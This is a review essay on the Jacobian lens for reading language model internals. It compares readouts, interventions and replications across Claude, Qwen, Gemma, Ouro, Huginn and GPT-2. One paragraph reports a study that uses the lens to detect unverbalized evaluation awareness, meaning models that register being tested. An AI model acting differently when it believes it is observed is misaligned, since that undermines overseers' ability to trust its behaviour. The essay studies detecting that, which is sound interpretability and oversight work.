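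| Map | Layers crossed | Similarity of whole states (cosine) | "Italy" survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, within one run of the stack | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, second run to third run | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The map between Ouro's runs preserves the state as a whole better than the Qwen map does, but it loses the concept. This result comes from one riddle, so it shows that whole-state scores can mislead, but not how often they do.

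Wang and Reid attribute the loss to Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of every run, not just the last, to give a good prediction when unembedded. Each run therefore ends by converting its results into a form close to words, and the next run converts them nonlinearly into its own internal form. An averaged linear map can't reproduce that second conversion.

As a result, the readout fails with the usual target, the final state. With that target, the Jacobian lens showed punctuation throughout the first three runs. When Wang and Reid used the end of each run as the target, the lens showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the first run and "Italy" in the second. The model and the fitting procedure were the same, so the layers had seemed empty only because of the target.

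In Ouro, two routes to the target layer, one direct and one through an intermediate layer, can agree almost perfectly even where neither preserves the concept. On a single prompt, the Jacobian from layer $v$ to layer $t$ equals the product of the Jacobians from $v$ to an intermediate layer $w$ and from $w$ to $t$. Jacobians averaged over prompts need not obey this rule. With $w$ at the end of a run, the direct average and the product of the two averages had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 1.00 on Ouro, compared with 0.69 to 0.95 for a cut through the middle of Qwen.

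On Huginn-0125, which repeats a block of four layers, the lens is limited mainly by the distance between the repeat it reads and the repeat it targets. Wang and Reid ran the block 16 times on the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". "Tokyo" ranked first at repeats 2 and 3 when the lens targeted repeat 4, at repeat 7 when it targeted repeat 8, and at repeats 10 and 11 when it targeted repeat 12. All these readouts came from the same run, so the answer was available throughout, and the choice of target determined at which repeats the lens ranked it first.

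With only four targets, concepts also seemed to accumulate as the model ran. This trend came from uneven distances between the states and their targets, and it disappeared from the repeated layers when each repeat had its own target.

Ordinary transformers don't have Ouro's boundaries, but their early layers are also the furthest from the final state. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether readouts from the first third of Sonnet 4.5 are noisy because those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or because the lens can't read them.

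### Changing the state along a lens direction

Interventions test more than similarity between vectors, because the model's real later layers have to act on the change. The simplest is ablation, which removes a state's component along a direction $d$ of length 1:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts. Gurnee and colleagues put the J-lens vectors for the old and new concepts side by side in a matrix $V$ and calculate the state's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which allows for vectors that are not at right angles. They then exchange the two coordinates:

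$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ switches the entries of $c$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the swap. Suppose the state is $(3, 1, 5)$ and the vectors are the first two coordinate axes. The swap gives $(1, 3, 5)$ at $\alpha = 1$ and $(-1, 5, 5)$ at $\alpha = 2$. The rest of the state is unchanged.

Some successful swaps are weaker evidence than others. In the previous section's experiment, in which the model thinks of an item and names it, swapping J-lens vectors succeeded in 88% of trials, while swapping the remainder of a concept vector succeeded in only 5%. The latter rate fell to zero when Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values throughout, so even the remainder had worked through J-lens directions. But a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model more likely, on average, to say a word, so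 we would expect adding the vector for "rugby" to make the model more likely to say "rugby".

Swapping an intermediate concept is a better test, because the expected answer is not one of the swapped words. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-hop prompts, the model's top answer matched the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

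The "spider" vector might still work by containing some of the vector for "8". If so, swapping intermediates such as "spider" should take effect at the same depth as swapping answers such as "8". The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three lenses on prompts of this kind by ablating each lens's direction for the intermediate concept. Ablating the Jacobian-lens direction changed the output about twice as much, by KL divergence, as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Ablation removes the state's entire component along a direction, and that component may be larger for one lens than for another, which could explain part of the gap. The Jacobian lens also did better in the swaps, where the model had to give a specific new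 answer rather than just change its output.

### When an intervention fails

The same swap can work for one kind of concept and fail completely for another. Gurnee and colleagues tested countries, numbers, months and animals, with 48 swaps for each, by asking different questions about the same concept, such as the capital, language and continent of France. At normal strength, the expected new answer ranked first in 42 of the 48 country swaps and none of the 48 number swaps. Across all four kinds, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength.

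The swaps failed mostly where the original concept's J-lens vector was barely present in the state. For numbers, this could mean that the model calculates with small integers in some other way, or that it uses a different direction for "three" from the one the lens assigns to the token. Swapping number vectors did work when the model had to report the length of a line of text. Replacing the vectors for the forties with those for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

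Later layers can also undo an intervention. Wang and Reid repeated the concept swaps on Ouro. They succeeded in 38% of trials when they kept the change in place through the second, third and fourth runs of the stack, and in 21% when they changed the second run alone. In the failed trials, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of the second run, then fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place.

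Their ablations gave a similar result. Removing one concept direction in the second run left all 42 previously correct answers correct, but removing ten left only 6 correct. An ablation with no effect may therefore mean that the model reconstructed the removed information.

### Controls for successful interventions

A successful swap needs a control because the direction may be broader than its label. *JLence* reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together, much as Gurnee and colleagues found on Claude. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same swap barely affected the answer to a question about Germany. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, it also changed the answer for Germany's capital from Berlin to Beijing, with a probability of 0.72. The direction replaced in Gemma was therefore closer to "European country" than to "France",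 and the four successful answers about France could not have shown this.

Ablations also need random controls, because removing any large part of a state can damage the model. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position of Sonnet 4.5, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell almost to zero, while performance on tasks such as sentiment classification barely changed.

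*JLence* did not reproduce this selective loss of reasoning. On the Gemma model, removing 40 fixed directions derived from the J-lens vectors lowered multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing 40 random directions lowered it by 31.8%. Simpler abilities fell by 17.4% when the J-lens directions were removed and by 42.9% when the random ones were. Removing fixed directions is cruder than removing the most active ones at each position, but *JLence* also tried the second method on the Qwen models and again found no selective loss.

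Wang and Reid's controls gave the lens stronger support. When they removed the J-lens direction of the concept in the question, Qwen3.6-27B still got 72% of its previously correct answers right, Ouro 71% and Huginn 61%. Removing an unrelated word's direction left every answer correct. The concept directions therefore matter to the answers, but the evidence that removing J-lens directions harms reasoning in particular is weaker for small open models than for Claude.

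### Causal directions and poor readouts

A direction can strongly affect the answer even if its word ranks low in the readout. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is the score for "the", which is about 5 on every text, and the second is the score for "Mars". Suppose also that the later layers answer "red" whenever the second coordinate is above 0.5, and something else otherwise. On the state $(5, 1)$, the readout ranks "the" first, but setting the second coordinate to zero changes the answer. "The" ranks first only because its score is high on every text, and the intervention leaves that score unchanged.

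Conversely, a word can rank first in the readout even when the later layers don't use its direction. This is one reason a lens can predict the next token well but provide weak directions for interventions, as the tuned lens does.

Gurnee and colleagues found a case of this in Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model passages in various languages and four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continuing the passage, and detecting a sentence in another language. The name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all four. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The readout "Spanish" was therefore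 correct in the last two tasks, even though the model did not need what it represented to do them.

The separation may depend on the model. In *JLence*, a similar swap on the Gemma model changed the continuation to French as well.

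## Do the readouts show the next word, a later word or an intermediate step?

In the ablation and swap experiments, the Jacobian lens provided stronger directions than the logit lens or the tuned lens. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the readouts themselves on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was the best of the three at finding intermediate concepts and the worst at predicting the next token.

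### Six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, which they call multihop, association, multilingual, order of operations, poetry and typo. Each prompt has an intermediate concept, always a single token, that the experimenters know in advance. For each prompt, they chose one position and looked for the concept in the readouts there.

The score builds on pass@k, which counts a hit at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it for a range of values of $k$, plotted it against $\log k$, and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first gets 1. We can work out what this rewards. Let $K$ be the largest $k$ in the range and $r$ the concept's best rank at any layer. The concept is missing for every $k$ below $r$ and present from $r$ onwards, so it contributes

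$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

or zero if $r$ is greater than $K$. With $K = 100$, rank 1 earns 1, rank 10 earns 0.5 and rank 100 earns nothing. Moving a concept from rank 10 to rank 1 is therefore worth as much as moving it from rank 100 to rank 10.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry.

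The score counts a hit at any layer, which probably makes the logit lens look closer to the Jacobian lens than it is. On the planet prompt, both lenses show "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. Below 58% of the model's depth, the logit lens gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea", while the Jacobian lens already shows "color". The score treats the two lenses alike because "Mars" appears somewhere in both. The difference is larger on two other prompts, one containing the sequence of a fluorescent protein and the other a face drawn in text characters. On both, the Jacobian lens shows a coherent series of concepts, while the logit lens shows mostly noise.

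The rule also makes it easy for any lens to score a hit. Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers, so at $k = 10$ up to 250 different words could count as hits. A random word would almost never be among them, but a related one might. A question about a planet could bring "Venus" and "Jupiter" into the lists whether or not the model had singled out Mars. Scoring wrong planets the same way would show how much of a lens's success comes from association.

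One of their other experiments comes close to having this control. The prompt contains a history of choices between A and B that ends in A, a statement that the last outcome made the model happy or sad, and an instruction to consider whether to repeat or switch and then reply with one letter. At the prompt's final full stop, the Jacobian lens shows "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. The two versions are nearly identical and both mention both strategies, so an echo of their wording can't explain why only the appropriate strategy ranks high.

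### Skipping ahead

Gurnee and colleagues say the tuned lens skips ahead to the output. It showed "red" early on the planet prompt, the next letter of the sequence on the protein prompt, and blank space on the poetry prompt and the drawn face.

These cases don't all have the same cause. With "red", the lens may be predicting an answer that the model hasn't computed yet. In the association and poetry sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a perfect next-token predictor would rank that token first. The tuned lens was trained to predict the next token, so it would fail on these sets even if it never predicted an answer before the model computed it.

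The concept may still be further down the list. "Mars", "big" and "nine" do appear in some of the tuned lens's readouts, ranked below likely outputs. Deleting the model's ten most likely next tokens from every readout before scoring would test this, and Gurnee and colleagues already exclude those tokens in their ablations. If the tuned lens then did nearly as well as the others, the concepts were present but outranked. Its near-zero scores on association and poetry, over a whole range of $k$, suggest that deleting ten tokens wouldn't be enough on those sets.

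Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that the Jacobian lens should be less prone to this. The lens measures the effect of a tiny change, such as a slightly stronger representation of basketball, and he considers such a change too small to set off further processing.

This seems right for steps that depend on a threshold, but less so for roughly linear steps. If the later layers turned "France" into "Paris" with nearly the same linear operation on every prompt, the averaged Jacobian would contain that operation, and the lens would show "Paris" early too.

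*JLence* reports a result that looks like this, using a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the Jacobian lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 and had "Paris" in the top five from layer 7 to layer 13. The logit lens ranked "Paris" between 173rd and 7,962nd in the middle layers and recovered it only around layer 22. *JLence* presents this as a success for the Jacobian lens, but if the tuned lens had shown the answer 15 layers early, we would probably call it skipping ahead. This prompt can't show which description is right, because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the model could link the two without going through France. A prompt about the capital of the country that has the Leaning Tower of Pisa would be a better test, because the answer is Rome and the tower is in another city.

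### Predicting the next token

Gurnee and colleagues also compared each lens's readout with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens predicted it best at every layer. The Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens. They call this "a feature rather than a defect" because they didn't design the lens to predict the output, and they say the directions that predict it best are not the ones that best expose or drive the computation.

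The reply is convincing for the tuned lens, since the test uses the measure it was trained on. It is less convincing for the logit lens, which had no training either. On multihop prompts, the logit lens finds nearly as many intermediates as the Jacobian lens and predicts the next token better, so finding intermediates doesn't fully explain poor prediction. Barez and colleagues divide the lenses by purpose: the logit and tuned lenses estimate the next token, and the Jacobian lens describes influence on outputs. The logit lens's results on the six sets don't fit that division neatly.

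If a match with the output counts as a success and a mismatch counts as a hidden thought, no readout can be evidence against the lens. Researchers therefore have to choose the target before they look at the readout. The six sets specify the target in advance for intermediate concepts, and the swaps also check that the model uses those concepts.

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because it fixes the order of the steps as well as the numbers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires 21, then 42, then 49. None of these appeared in the readout in the first third of the network. Their rankings rose together at first, then separated at around 71% of the depth, where 21 ranked first. The number 42 ranked first about eight percentage points later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. Any lens should show 49 last, because it is the output,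 but we would not expect a lens that merely listed plausible numbers to put 21 before 42.

### Words the model might say later

In Nanda's account, the Jacobian lens finds intermediate steps because they are linked to later text. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as basketball and Chicago before it is clear which of them it will need. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but likely to appear later in the text. A lens that averages over later positions should therefore rank it higher than a lens based only on the next token.

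He supports this with Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of lens recipes, in which Jacobian lenses restricted to the same position only mildly outperformed the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues add that even these restricted lenses looked better than the logit lens in earlier layers, an advantage that a score counting any layer would mostly not capture. Yan and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B partly agree, because leaving out later positions reduced their lens's performance more on multi-step reasoning than on their tasks as a whole.

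If the lens shows what a model might say later, we can check it against what the model does say. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* does this by reading the state at the header that opens the model's reply, before the reply has begun, and predicting whether a particular marker will appear. With Anthropic's list of evaluation words, the median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely better than chance (0.5). A longer list, scored as the difference between two groups of words, raised the median to 0.717. The best result was 0.821 on ordinary chat prompts, and the worst was 0.516 on the Triggers benchmark.

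The lens and the states were the same in both cases, so the gain came entirely from which words were counted and how. A weak result on later text may mean that the experimenter looked for the wrong words. Conversely, someone who tries many word lists and keeps the best one will find some signal by chance.

Readouts can also be tested against whether the model's answer is correct, which doesn't depend on the lens. A different collection of lenses, also called *jspace-lenses*, covers four Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B. It includes a classifier that uses ten features of the readouts to predict wrong answers to trivia questions. Its creator trained the classifier on one Gemma model, and it reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78 on the others. This is useful in practice but only weak evidence that the words in the readouts are right, since a scattered list can signal uncertainty whatever words it contains.

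### Readouts and reported answers

In the experiment where Sonnet 4.5 thinks of an item and then names it, the item is also the next token. Gurnee and colleagues ranked ten candidate answers by their Jacobian-lens scores just before the name, and compared this ranking with the one given by the model's next-token scores. Across 14 categories, the two rankings were typically highly correlated, and the correlation rose towards the end of the middle band.

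A lens can do well on this ten-candidate comparison and still predict the next token badly. Suppose it scores "Soccer" 4, "Rugby" 3, "Tennis" 2 and "sport" 9, while the model's own scores are 12, 8, 7 and 1. The lens ranks the three sports in the same order as the model, but it wrongly puts "sport" first. Restricting the comparison to ten candidates leaves out words that describe the task, which the Jacobian lens tends to rank highly.

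Some of the correlation could come from how common the words are. "Soccer" is a more frequent word than "curling", so the lens and the model might both score it higher even if the model hasn't chosen anything. Correlating the model's scores with lens readouts from an unrelated prompt could measure this effect. The swaps show that the lens directions influence the reported answer, but not how much of the correlation would remain after correcting for word frequency.

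### Agreement by depth

Gurnee and colleagues also used ordinary text to compare the lenses' vectors for each token and their readouts. In about the first third of the model's layers, no two lenses agree on their readouts. The Jacobian lens's vectors occupy only a small part of the available dimensions at these depths, so they are almost at right angles to those of the other two lenses.

Between 38% and 58% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens begins to recover intermediate steps, while the logit lens mostly doesn't. The cosine similarity between their vectors rises from near zero to about 0.7, but their top words still rarely match. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so about half of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other vector. If a state is large along those perpendicular directions, the two lenses can rank its words quite differently.

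From 62% to 92% depth, the logit lens also begins to show useful intermediate steps, and its readouts grow steadily more similar to the Jacobian lens's. The tuned lens continues to show the expected output instead. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge on the next token.

The agreement between the Jacobian and logit lenses at 62% to 92% depth is more informative than their convergence at the end, but the two lenses aren't independent. They use the same unembedding, and the averaged Jacobian includes the identity map that defines the logit lens.

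Comparing neighbouring positions gives better evidence that the middle readouts aren't simply next-token predictions. In the middle band, the Jacobian lens's top word tends to stay on top for several tokens, more often than when the positions are shuffled. In the last layers, this persistence falls back towards the shuffled level. A next-token prediction would have to change with almost every token, whereas a topic or an unfinished task can last for a whole passage. The shuffled comparison also rules out the explanation that a few common words top every list.

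### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Anthropic invited Nanda's review and published it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). For the review, Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and skipped the first four tokens of each. They had to write new versions of the six sets of questions to suit a weaker model.

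| Prompt set | Jacobian lens against logit lens on Claude | Nanda's verdict on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | modest lead | ambiguous |
| Association | modest lead | low scores, but counted as replicated |
| Multilingual | substantial lead | replicated |
| Order of operations | substantial lead | failed |
| Poetry | substantial lead | failed |
| Typo | substantial lead | replicated |

They scored readouts by the harmonic mean of the concept's rank, which gives the best cases much more weight than Gurnee and colleagues' area score does. A lens that ranks one concept first and another hundredth gets a harmonic mean of about 2, while a lens that ranks both tenth gets 10. The area score treats the two lenses as equal. The two studies' scores therefore aren't comparable, even where their conclusions agree.

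The multihop result looked weak but positive until the team found that swapping the answer worked better throughout than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. With pairs such as France and Paris, the model may represent the capital as the country plus a fixed offset, which would make a second step unnecessary. On Claude, by contrast, the intermediate swaps took effect earlier than the answer swaps.

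Nanda counts association as a success because the lens ranked relevant words much higher than other words, and the test accepted only one answer as correct. This judgement is reasonable, but he made it by inspecting examples after seeing the scores. On a strict count, two of the six sets clearly replicated. His conclusion that the paper's core claims hold on Qwen also rests on other experiments, including swaps of reported answers, which had a weak but positive effect.

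He says the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to mistakes by his team or to the model's lower ability. Elsewhere in the review, he notes that many models split numbers into single digits. In such a model, an intermediate result like 21 has no token of its own, so the lens could miss it even if the model had calculated it.

The team also found words that match none of the usual targets. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", followed by "song" or "poem". These tokens also appeared on other ambiguous texts, such as crossword clues and puns, but less often once extra text made the meaning clear. When the team pushed the model's state away from these tokens' directions, the model recognised puns and rhymes less often. They call the finding preliminary because they chose the prompts by hand and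 steering can simply disrupt a model. If the finding is correct, a readout can contain the name of a step as well as its result.

Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an interactive page for trying the method, includes one example on Qwen, where "spiders" is the top entry for the question about the animal that spins webs.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

The best-known negative result concerns much smaller models and a different target, the model's own next token. The experimenter fitted a Jacobian lens to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and checked how highly it ranked that token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. It gave the token a median rank in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. A coding error probably isn't the cause, because the Jacobian lens passed both the identity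 check and a comparison with small nudges to the state.

On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the experimenter counts the Jacobian lens as better than the logit lens at one of 23 layers. The reported ranks at that layer are 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, which is a tie at best.

Increasing the number of sequences from 30 to 150 barely changed the results, but skipping the first positions of each text made a much bigger difference. The average of the early layers' median ranks improved from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. The Jacobian lens still did worse at every layer, but the twentyfold improvement suggests that unusual states at the start of each text had dominated the average.

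In one variant, the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries. This version of the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers because it predicted common tokens on every prompt. Only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. The entries that were kept mostly involved two directions in which GPT-2's states are always extremely large.

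The experimenter also tested later words, which should have suited the Jacobian lens better. On the small model, the Jacobian lens gave the words one to five tokens ahead log-probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, which is thousands of times less probability. On the medium model, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at one token ahead to 7.3 at five. The experimenter takes this growth as a sign that larger models won't fix the problem. However, the gap was smaller on the medium model than on the small one at every distance.

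This is a failure by the lens's own standard, though the test is harsh. Many of the next five words in any text are words like "of" and "the", which we wouldn't expect a readout of the topic to rank high. Log-probability also depends on how confident a lens is, so a lens that puts most of its probability on a few words scores badly whenever those words are wrong. A fairer test of what the Jacobian lens is meant to show would rank only the content words of the later text and compare them with content words from an unrelated text.

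### Size, architecture or metric?

*JLence* measured how often each lens's top word matches the model's top prediction. Putting its results next to the others gives a series of next-token tests on models of very different sizes:

| Model | Measure | Jacobian lens against logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | median rank | behind at all 11 layers |
| GPT-2 medium | median rank | 1 claimed win in 23 layers |
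| Qwen2.5-1.5B | top-word match | level or behind in the middle |
| Qwen2.5-7B | top-word match | ahead in the middle (0.107 to 0.027 at layer 19) |
| Gemma 2 9B | top-word match | ahead in the middle, behind near the end |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | KL divergence | behind through most of the network |

The GPT-2 and Claude results seem to conflict mostly because they concern different targets. The Jacobian lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens on both models. Its success on Claude was in reading out intermediate concepts, which the GPT-2 experiment didn't measure. That might not be possible on GPT-2, because a model that small probably can't answer many two-step questions in a single pass. If so, there is no intermediate step to find.

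The target can't explain why the lens is ahead on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Model size may be part of the reason, since the two Qwen models belong to the same family and *JLence* tested them with the same code. But the lens is behind again on Sonnet 4.5, which is presumably much larger than either Qwen model.

The difference between the measures could account for this. When the model is certain of its next word, KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the lens gives that word. Suppose one lens gives the model's word a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.001 on another, while a second lens gives it 0.2 on both and ranks another word first each time. The first lens matches the model's top word half the time and the second never does, but the first has the higher average divergence, 3.5 compared with 1.6. A Jacobian lens with sharp readouts could therefore match the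 top word more often than another lens on the same model and still have a higher KL divergence.

How much a better map improves on the logit lens also depends on the model's architecture. Belrose and colleagues had found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 and badly on several other models, so there is unusually little room for improvement on GPT-2. One of Wang and Reid's models wrote a sentence about a boot striking a sphere, avoiding the word "ball". At a middle layer, the Jacobian lens gave the name of the unmentioned sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation at around 0.001. On Huginn-0125, the logit lens already found the right word everywhere, though weakly, and the Jacobian lens mainly made it stand out more.

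A controlled comparison across models is now possible. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on Hugging Face, includes lenses for Qwen3.5 at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all fitted on 25 prompts with the same target layer and the same number of skipped positions. Running the six sets and the next-token tests on all three models would vary size while keeping these fitting settings fixed. Adding the collection's lens for Gemma 3 27B would then vary the architecture at about the same size as the largest Qwen model. The prompts would have to be easy enough for the smallest model to answer. Otherwise, a missing intermediate step might just mean that the model never computed it.

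## Do results from fill-in-the-blank prompts carry over to free generation?

Most of the evidence that the Jacobian lens finds intermediate concepts comes from cloze (fill-in-the-blank) prompts, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The only correct answer is a single token that must come next, so the experimenter knows in advance where to read the state and which token to look for.

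In free generation, the model writes a reply token by token, and the answer has no fixed position. If a user asks the same question in a chat, the model might begin with "The" and write "eight" several tokens later, or it might write "8" instead. If it samples its tokens, the wording can change from one run to the next. It might also reply "A spider has eight legs." Because "spider" appears in that reply, it would no longer be an intermediate concept, and the same readout would count as a match with later text.

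A transformer's states depend only on the tokens it has processed, whoever wrote them. Once a model has written "The number of legs is", its own text is a fill-in-the-blank prompt, and we would expect the lens to work there as it does on other such prompts. We can't infer from fill-in-the-blank results what the readouts show earlier in the reply, or in text that has no blank to fill.

### Matching words and matching meaning

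Exact agreement is a much harsher standard for a whole reply than for one token. Suppose that a readout's top word matches the model's token at 90% of positions. If the misses are independent, the chance of matching all of a 20-token reply is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

The rate per token doesn't determine how many replies match completely. If all the misses fell in the same tenth of replies, the other 90% would match. A miss may also not matter much, as when the readout shows "combat" and the model writes "fight", which means roughly the same thing.

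Sampling also limits how often any readout can match the model's output. If the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.7 and samples from its distribution, a lens that always ranks that token first will match the sampled token 70% of the time. No lens that reads only the state could do better, because which token gets sampled is random. Comparing the lens with the model's top token, or with several sampled replies, avoids counting that randomness as lens error.

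### What a test has to fix in advance

The longer the reply, the more likely an irrelevant word is to appear in a readout by chance. Reading a 100-token reply at 25 layers produces 2,500 ranked lists of words. If an irrelevant word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the top ten of any one list, and the lists are independent, it will appear in at least one top ten with probability $1 - 0.9999^{2500} \approx 0.22$. Neighbouring lists resemble one another, so the real figure would differ, but chance matches would still occur. The experimenter therefore has to choose the positions and layers before looking, or average over all of them.

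The scoring rule also has to suit free generation. Searching a reply for "Paris" would count "The capital is London, not Paris" as a full match. Human judges can instead score replies by meaning, provided they don't know which condition each reply came from. To score the readout by meaning, the experimenter can list related words before seeing any results.

A test also needs a baseline that uses only the text. Generated text often reveals what the lens is supposed to detect, and a model's states contain a lot of information about the text it has just processed. If a classifier given only the text does as well as the lens, the lens hasn't shown anything that a careful reader would miss. In a cloze prompt about a spider, the experimenter can partly avoid this problem by leaving out the word "spider", but can't do the same for text that the model writes itself.

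Which model wrote the text also matters. A test of whether a model's reasoning reflects how it reached its answer has to use hidden states from the model that wrote the reasoning.

### Concepts longer than one token

Free text contains many names and phrases that have no single token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the Jacobian lens is limited to one vector per vocabulary token, so the lens can show "black" but not "black hole". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't help much, because "hole black" has the same sum, and "black" could belong to "black coffee".

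*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* tests a method called Concept Lens that builds on the fragments. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon" and the intermediate concept is "black hole". At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens then works in two stages:

1. It gives the model the prompt again along with a high-ranking fragment, such as "black", and asks it to complete the concept. This produces a list of candidates.
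2. It asks the model to keep each candidate in mind while reading an unrelated sentence about the capital of France. The average state over that sentence, minus what is common to all candidates, gives a vector for the concept. The method ranks candidates by how closely their vectors agree in direction with the original state, after a Jacobian has transported both.

The test used 2,400 cloze prompts in 1,200 pairs, on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The comparison was the template lens, which needs a list of concepts in advance. A hit means that the right concept reached the top ten at any layer of the middle band. The averages over the five models are:

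| Method | Target among the candidates | Target in top ten | Top ten if the target is always added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with Jacobian lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the gap in the third column comes from differences in which concepts each method can rank. The template lens's list of 38,400 concepts contained only a quarter of the targets. When a target was on the list, the template lens ranked it in the top ten 84% of the time, the same rate as Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens. But the two rates cover different prompts, and when both methods had every target available, Concept Lens did better by 15 percentage points.

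The model sees the prompt in the first stage, so its answers could come from the text alone. Given the prompt and the right first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases, but a person who knows some physics could also complete "black" from the prompt. The second stage is better evidence because replacing the state with that of the paired prompt, while keeping the candidates and their vectors fixed, shifted the ranking towards the paired prompt's concept. Agreement with the state also ranked the targets better than the model's probability of writing them did.

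The study doesn't isolate the effect of concept length, because its single-token results come from 103 of the original multihop prompts and its longer concepts come from its own set. For the longer concepts, that comparison also counts a hit when only the first token appears. A separate check holds the concept constant by taking 500 words that are single tokens in all five models, splitting each in two ("air" and "port" for "airport"), and deriving a vector from the pieces. That vector was closest to the word's own J-lens vector in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, against at most 66.8% for using the first fragment's vector or the average of both. The method can therefore build the right direction from two tokens, which is necessary for finding a two-token concept in the middle of a task but doesn't show that the method can find one there.

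Swapping one concept's vector for its partner's brought the partner's answer into the model's top ten words in 28% to 61% of trials, depending on the model and lens. The rate was 7% to 28% with the template lens and at most 5% with random directions. The model wouldn't necessarily write a word in its top ten, so these rates don't measure how often a full reply would change.

The oracle lens, another of Gurnee and colleagues' extensions, drops the fixed list by training additional models to generate phrases from a state and to reconstruct representations of them. This makes it more flexible, but it is no longer a linear readout because a trained model produces the words. It also takes a lot of compute. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* estimates that preparing it for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The template lens takes 20 to 30 hours plus up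 to $2,000 for generating text, and Concept Lens takes about six minutes for all 52 layers it reads in Qwen3.6-27B.

Phrases also make it easier to distinguish text the model is about to write from a comment on the situation. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two logic puzzles, one consistent and one contradictory. For the consistent puzzle, Concept Lens ranked "youngest person" highly, which is close to the reply. For the contradictory one, it ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly, but the model never mentioned a contradiction. A score based on later text would count the second readout as a failure, though it is more informative than the first. The prompts differ, however, so a reader could have found the contradiction in the text without a lens.

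### Predicting a mark in the model's own reply

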